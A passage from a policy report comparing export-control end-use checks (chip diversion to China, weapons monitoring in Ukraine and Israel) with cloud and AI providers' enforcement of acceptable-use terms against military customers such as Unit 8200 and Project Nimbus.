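Few people do this work. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, the bureau had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in 10 locations. The bureau as a whole grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, but GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan. Congress has since funded more officers. In some countries, Commerce staff whose main job is to promote American exports also check on firearms buyers, and GAO warned that the bureau could not be sure these checks were impartial.

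Some of the program's problems would remain even with more officers. Of the 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong, officers never carried out 23, and specialists left another 76 open past the deadline, some for years. The bureau's managers learned about this backlog from the auditors. After 13 checks with bad results, nobody put the buyers on the watch list.

### AI chips diverted to China

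The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It later relaxed the rules somewhat, and in January 2026 it began reviewing license applications case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 (Institute for Progress, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, 2026).

Smugglers have nonetheless taken large numbers of chips to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 were equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's AI computing power. That figure is a median, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

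Epoch's researchers estimated the total in two ways. They added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected schemes. They also multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by how much each seemed to sell, a method they took from CNAS. The two results, about 530,000 and 700,000, are close, but both depend on guesses. For instance, the researchers assumed that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

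Customs records provide some separate evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in how customs offices classify goods may also explain some of the gap.

The largest prosecution shows how a buyer can try to defeat an inspection. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 while falsely presenting itself as the end user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

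Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer that August. By then, prosecutors say, the defendants had filled a rented warehouse with thousands of nonworking replicas. The auditors counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). During another inspection, the company's auditor was off site being entertained at the buyer's expense, according to the account of the indictment in The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*. The defendants later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce inspector, and a security camera filmed them using a hair dryer to move the serial-number stickers.

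Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, reported in October that one of the three defendants, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, had pleaded guilty. Another, a Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and the third is at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Also in October, prosecutors charged a California business owner with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

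Commerce normally gives notice of a check, which leaves a dishonest buyer time to prepare. The auditors also relied on boxes and stickers, which are easy to fake. The signature used in hardware attestation would be much harder to fake.

### Weapons in Ukraine and Israel

Golden Sentry's inspectors deal with friendly governments, some of them at war. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) examined the most closely monitored weapons that the United States had sent to Ukraine, worth $1.699 billion. In June 2023, serial-number counts were overdue for $1.005 billion worth of these weapons, or 59 percent by value. The Pentagon therefore could not rule out from its records that some had been lost or sold, though an overdue count does not mean that any were.

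American staff often could not reach weapons near the fighting. In 2022 the Pentagon changed its manual to let partners in war zones count the weapons themselves and report the results. The Intercept (2025) reports that later reviews in Ukraine found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its monitoring.

In Israel, by contrast, the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the closely monitored items by November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza (Defense News, 2025). The inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Both countries depended on American weapons and had reason to cooperate, so staff and access probably explain the difference better than goodwill does.

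### Where an item is, and what the buyer does with it

Under American arms law, a government breaks its agreement if it uses a weapon for an unauthorized purpose, passes it to someone else without permission, or fails to keep it secure. Golden Sentry's inspectors examine locks, seals and serial numbers, which provide good evidence about security and transfers but very little about purpose. A perfect count would establish that a missile is still in its crate, but not what the army hit with the missiles it fired.

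GAO concluded in 2022 that the monitoring was "not designed to identify" use for unauthorized purposes, and recommended that the Pentagon evaluate the program. Two years later, Pentagon officials were still working with State on a study. Officials do learn of possible violations in other ways, including from the news or social media (12 of the 158 incidents on file) and from the foreign governments themselves (15). In 2023, State also set up a process that starts from reports that a foreign force had harmed civilians with American weapons, rather than from an inventory.

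Even when officials suspect misuse, they may be unable to call it a violation. In one case GAO reviewed, a foreign government appeared to be using an American aircraft for an unauthorized purpose. State found no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on the aircraft's use. An AI developer whose contract bans "unconstrained monitoring" could easily face the same problem.

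The other two programs are also supposed to examine use, but their results are mostly about who has an item and where. The most common reason for an unfavorable Blue Lantern result in fiscal 2025 was that the buyer refused to cooperate (55 cases). In other cases, officials could not confirm an order or delivery (20), could not confirm that the buyer existed (9) or found poor storage (5). In 29 cases, they had adverse information about a buyer or thought the buyer was unreliable. Those cases might include misuse, but no category is specifically about it. A visiting Commerce officer can see what a machine tool is making that day, but not what it made the week before.

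Export rules for AI chips largely govern where the chips are. Epoch points out that Chinese customers may generally rent computing power from data centers outside China, subject to sanctions screening and some limits on use. A server in Malaysia can therefore pass an inspection while a Chinese company trains a model on it. In November 2026, Commerce announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia and four other countries would need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This extends the controls to more places and buyers but gives inspectors no way to see what a chip is computing.

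The AI contracts contain the same two kinds of limits. OpenAI's promise that its models will run only in the cloud limits where they are, and the Pentagon's assurance that the National Security Agency will not use them under the agreement limits who has them. An auditor could check both against a list of servers and accounts. The bans on mass surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons limit the purposes the models can serve, and inspectors have rarely managed to verify purpose even for aircraft and missiles.

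### How far the comparison holds

Enforcement would be harder for a developer than the export record suggests. Commerce can refuse a license, blacklist a buyer and send a case to prosecutors. A developer has no such powers over the Pentagon, while the Pentagon can penalize the developer, as it did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. If the threat of 20 years in prison has not stopped chip smuggling, a developer's threat to complain to a contracting officer will not deter anyone determined to break the terms.

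A smuggler makes an end-use promise intending to break it, whereas most military officers follow clear orders, and the Pentagon has its own lawyers and inspectors. If the department signed a precise ban and told its staff about it, most of them would probably comply even if no outsider ever checked. Smuggling figures are therefore a poor guide to how a military customer would behave. A dispute with the Pentagon would more likely be over what the words allow, as in the argument over the aircraft, than over deliberate deception, as with the warehouse full of fake servers.

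Golden Sentry is the closest parallel, because there too the seller wants to keep a government as a customer. Since 2019, State has reported three violations to Congress. GAO studied 12 incidents and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the governments involved while the investigations were open. State could not produce records of findings or actions for 10 of the 12. A defense official said that embassy staff might not report badly secured night vision devices because they feared harming relations with the host country. A developer with a large defense contract would have similar reasons not to examine closely how the customer uses its models.

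AI developers have one advantage over chip exporters in enforcing end-use promises. An exporter cannot recall a chip once it has shipped, and an inspector who finds it in the right rack still doesn't know what it computed last month. A hosted model's logs provide evidence of what the customer used it for, and whoever runs the servers can withdraw the model, as cloud companies sometimes do. On a classified network, though, the developer has this advantage only if the contract grants it.

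The advantage disappears if the developer hands over the model's weights. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory count would not reveal the theft as it would for a stolen chip.

Developers could also borrow a rule from export controls, under which a buyer who refuses an inspection gets a bad rating even if the inspector can't prove a breach. An AI contract could likewise let the developer withhold the next version of the model if the Pentagon has not shown the logs to a cleared reviewer by a set date. The rule would work only if the developer were willing to apply it. Commerce can put buyers it was unable to verify on a public list that restricts their trade, but none of the 29 unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 led to a listing.

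## What the record of cloud providers' acceptable-use policies shows

Cloud companies have sometimes switched off a service that a customer was using. Microsoft did this in September 2025 to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit that does roughly the work of the US National Security Agency. The case is the closest precedent for an AI developer that wants to enforce its usage terms against an army. Much of it is public because journalists obtained internal files and Microsoft published several statements.

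### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israel's Ministry of Defense buys software, cloud storage and AI services from Microsoft as an ordinary commercial customer, so Microsoft's acceptable-use policy applies to it. In 2025, after press reports about the military's use of these services in the Gaza war, Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. On May 15, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms.

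Microsoft also disclosed that it cannot see software that customers run on their own servers and devices, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. The review covered neither. These gaps weakened the finding, since Microsoft would have had no evidence of anything the military did there.

Less than three months later, on August 6, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* relies on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. Azure let the unit keep the calls of millions of people, up from the tens of thousands of suspects whose calls fit on its own servers, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour." The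 documents suggest that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or about 200 million hours of audio, but they do not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

A lack of storage space had limited this surveillance, much as a lack of analysts' time once limited the profiling of a whole city. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, while several others insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

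The evidence conflicts on how much Microsoft knew. The company said it had never known about the surveillance and had worked with the unit on cybersecurity. But the unit had told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data, including top-secret material, to Azure, and it was in daily contact with Microsoft's engineers. An intelligence source said that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to learn exactly what the files were, but knew that they were audio and that the unit had run out of storage space. Executives in the United States may have known less.

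### What the second review could establish

On August 15, Microsoft announced a new review by the law firm Covington & Burling because the Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations." Microsoft said its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the storage and AI subscriptions of Israel's Ministry of Defense. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

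The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails, and never opened the ministry's files. Smith attributed this to Microsoft's privacy commitments, not to any technical obstacle. Banks and hospitals rely on the same commitments, so Microsoft had good reason to keep them. But keeping them meant that Microsoft could establish only how much data the ministry stored and where, not what was in the recordings. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access."

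Some news reports went further than Microsoft did. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek stated that the review "had determined" that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, a finding Microsoft has not announced. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, explains that the company gave the ministry an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. Microsoft therefore acted on a strong suspicion and left the customer to answer it, much as export officials penalize a buyer whose use they cannot verify. An AI developer that cannot read a military's prompts could do the same if its contract let it suspend service on reasonable suspicion.

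Microsoft presumably had most of the same business records in May, when it found nothing. By August, journalists had told the investigators which unit, which country and what kind of file to look for. The first review had also concentrated on whether the technology had harmed people in Gaza, and a large storage bill would not have suggested that it had.

A developer that charges by use could likewise watch its invoices for sudden increases, but this would detect bulk storage much better than misuse of a model. The hypothetical Army unit that profiled a million residents sent one in every 30 requests on its network that month, so its project would have added only about 3 percent to the bill.

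### Where the recordings went

The recordings had apparently left Microsoft's servers by the time the company acted. Unit 8200 seemed to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions, and there is no public confirmation that Amazon received the recordings. The project probably continued after Microsoft ended its part in it.

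Press reports in May 2026 said that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business. EFF, a digital rights group, had just joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. It complained that the public had to infer the connection between the firing and the investigation. *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that Microsoft closed the inquiry on June 4. The inquiry's factual findings had not changed. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The Decoder points out that the report does not mention the staff departures in Israel.

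Microsoft withdrew certain subscriptions from the ministry but still sells it software, cloud services and AI services, including translation. It also still helps to protect Israeli government networks.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon serve the Israeli government under a contract whose terms Israel wrote. In 2021 they won the contract, a $1.2 billion deal called Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing and AI to ministries, security services and the military for at least seven years. Before the bid, a Google lawyer warned executives that the contract would be "non negotiable."

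In an internal risk assessment from January 2021, Google noted that customers of Project Nimbus, an Israeli government cloud contract, could use the services "for any reason except violation of applicable law," meaning Israeli law. The assessment is quoted in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). These terms resemble the Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard, which Hegseth ordered five years later. Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into what the customers did. In a second assessment, written after it won the contract, Google warned that any conflict between its terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the customer's favor, and that Israel could extend the contract for up to 23 years, with little chance for Google to leave.

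Google has repeatedly said that the Israeli ministries using Project Nimbus agree to comply with its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (The Intercept, 2024) cites an Israeli government overview of the contract, according to which "Adjusted Terms of Service" are "the only terms that shall apply." The Finance Ministry will not release the adjusted terms. When reporters asked one of the ministry's lawyers in 2021 whether a company could cut off service, the lawyer replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no."

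In October 2025, +972 Magazine and the Guardian reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents that included a final version of the contract. According to their report, the contract forbids Google and Amazon to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. A company that restricted use anyway would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept these terms.

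The New York Times, however, reported in 2024 on Google documents showing that Israel had refused to put Google's AI principles in the contract but had accepted Google's right to suspend customers who violated its policies (reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*). Both reports could be accurate if that right is narrow. Google's second assessment treated the acceptable-use policy as a rule against things like viruses and sexual images, and rated the risk of Israel breaking it as low. A right limited to such violations would not help Google stop surveillance. If the reports conflict, the final contract is better evidence than Google's internal summaries, but no party has published it.

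Google said in response to the 2025 report that it had been "very clear" about the terms that govern Nimbus and that nothing had changed. Its response did not explain what the adjusted terms allow. An Amazon spokesperson said the company does not discuss customers without their consent and does not "have visibility into their workloads." The Finance Ministry said the agreements protect Israel's vital interests and are confidential.

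Google's human rights consultants recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military, as Google had done with sensitive customers in other countries. Google supplied the tools anyway. It expected Israel's Defense Ministry to bring in $525 million by 2028, more than twice as much as the rest of the country's central government.

### A case in which the supplier took no public action

The latest disclosure about Amazon, Nimbus's other supplier, came on November 16, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* relays a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. Early in the Gaza war, the Israeli military reportedly sent 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv and analyzed them with Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, to look for Israeli hostages and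 people it suspected of terrorism.

Amazon repeated that it has no visibility into customers' workloads. That may be true of the photographs, but the military reportedly notified Amazon of the upload in early 2024, so the company may have known what kind of project it was. There was also an earlier warning in 2024, when Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza* covered similar reporting.

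Amazon does not appear to have announced a review or suspension by early December. The military may not have broken any rule. The reported Nimbus terms would allow the project, and many people who object to mass surveillance would still defend a search for hostages. But Amazon has not published the terms that apply, so outsiders cannot tell whether it declined to enforce a rule or had no relevant rule.

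### What prompted Amazon to act in other cases

Amazon has sometimes acted quickly against private companies. On July 18, 2021, Amnesty International published forensic evidence that NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells phone-hacking software to governments, was using Amazon's cloud. The next day Amazon said it had shut down the accounts and infrastructure involved. But the news site Motherboard had reported in May 2020 that NSO used Amazon's servers to deliver malicious software, and Amazon is not known to have acted in the 14 months that followed.

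On January 10, 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American right. Over the previous several weeks, Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. The posts were public, so Amazon did not need access to private data. Parler was back online with another host in about five weeks.

Amazon stopped selling face recognition to American police by changing its rules rather than enforcing existing ones. *Amazon and Google Are Cultivating Quiet Ties With Police and Military* (Meyer, 2018) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 40 other groups had demanded that Amazon stop letting governments use its Rekognition product, whose customers included an Oregon sheriff's office with a database of 300,000 mugshots. Amazon kept selling it to police for two more years. In June 2020, during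 the protests over George Floyd's murder, Amazon suspended police use for a year to give Congress time to pass rules, and later extended the suspension indefinitely. The suspension does not cover armies, so it would not have stopped the Israeli military from using Rekognition.

| Customer and supplier | Rule invoked | Who discovered the use | Time to action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 (Microsoft) | Ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Journalists, from leaks and intelligence sources | 50 days after the August 2025 story; about three years after storage began | Some services disabled; recordings reportedly moved first |
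| Israeli military's photographs (Amazon) | None | Journalists, from leaks and military sources | No action announced | Service apparently continues |
| NSO Group (Amazon) | Amazon named no specific rule | Motherboard in 2020; Amnesty in 2021 | One day after Amnesty's report; 14 months after Motherboard's | Accounts closed |
| Parler (Amazon) | Ban on content that encourages violence | Nobody had to; the posts were public | Several weeks after Amazon's first warnings | Service suspended; Parler found another host |
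| US police (Amazon) | None; Amazon changed its terms | The ACLU, through public records | Two years after the groups' demand | Face recognition suspended for police |

When the use was hidden, someone outside the supplier exposed it. Publicity mattered more than the first report of a problem. Amazon acted against NSO only after newspapers around the world had covered the story, and against Parler only after the Capitol attack. Amazon moved fastest against private companies, but five cases are too few to show whether this was because the companies were small, their conduct was clearer, or no government had negotiated their contracts.

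The table also omits cases that never became public. Some customers surely break the rules without being caught, and counting those violations would make enforcement look worse, while counting the requests that suppliers quietly refuse would make it look better. Microsoft mentioned only in passing that it had turned down some of Israel's requests for emergency help after the attacks of October 7, 2023, and Google's decisions to withhold AI tools in other countries became public only through a leak. Breaches that suppliers stop early and privately don't make the news, so the public record exaggerates how much enforcement depends on journalists.

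### Foreign governments and the supplier's own

An American company can enforce its terms against a foreign military more easily than against the Pentagon. Microsoft's standard commercial terms let it disable services to Unit 8200 while Israel's defense ministry could still contest the decision. An ordinary US federal contract would not have allowed this. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but it could not cut Microsoft off from American defense contractors or invoke the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do to Anthropic. Microsoft once estimated that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, a small sum for a company with annual revenue of more than $280 billion.

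The Pentagon's argument from democratic accountability is also weaker when the customer is foreign, because an American supplier owes less deference to another country's government than to its own. The Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls Unit 8200 stored also could not vote for Israel's government. Smith defended Microsoft's decision more simply, saying that every company decides "what products and services to offer." Anthropic made much the same argument to the Pentagon five months later and lost its contract.

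Other countries' laws can also help restrain a foreign customer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that a civil liberties group could complain to Ireland's data protection regulator because the recordings were in Europe. Israel's Justice Ministry had warned in 2022 that French and German supply-chain laws might lead to orders restricting Israel's cloud services. The Nimbus contract reduces that risk because it is under Israeli jurisdiction. It also reportedly requires Google and Amazon to send Israel a payment if a foreign court secretly orders them to hand over Israel's data, with the amount indicating the country (1,000 shekels for the United States, whose dialing code is 1). Both companies deny evading their legal obligations. Foreign courts and regulators are unlikely to have authority over an American model on an American classified network.

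However, a supplier may find it harder to learn what a foreign customer is doing. The Nimbus contract required Google to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who receive information from the government that they are not allowed to share with the company. Cleared engineers at the Pentagon work under similar rules, but an American developer can seek clearances for its executives, so someone with the authority to end the contract might hear about a problem.
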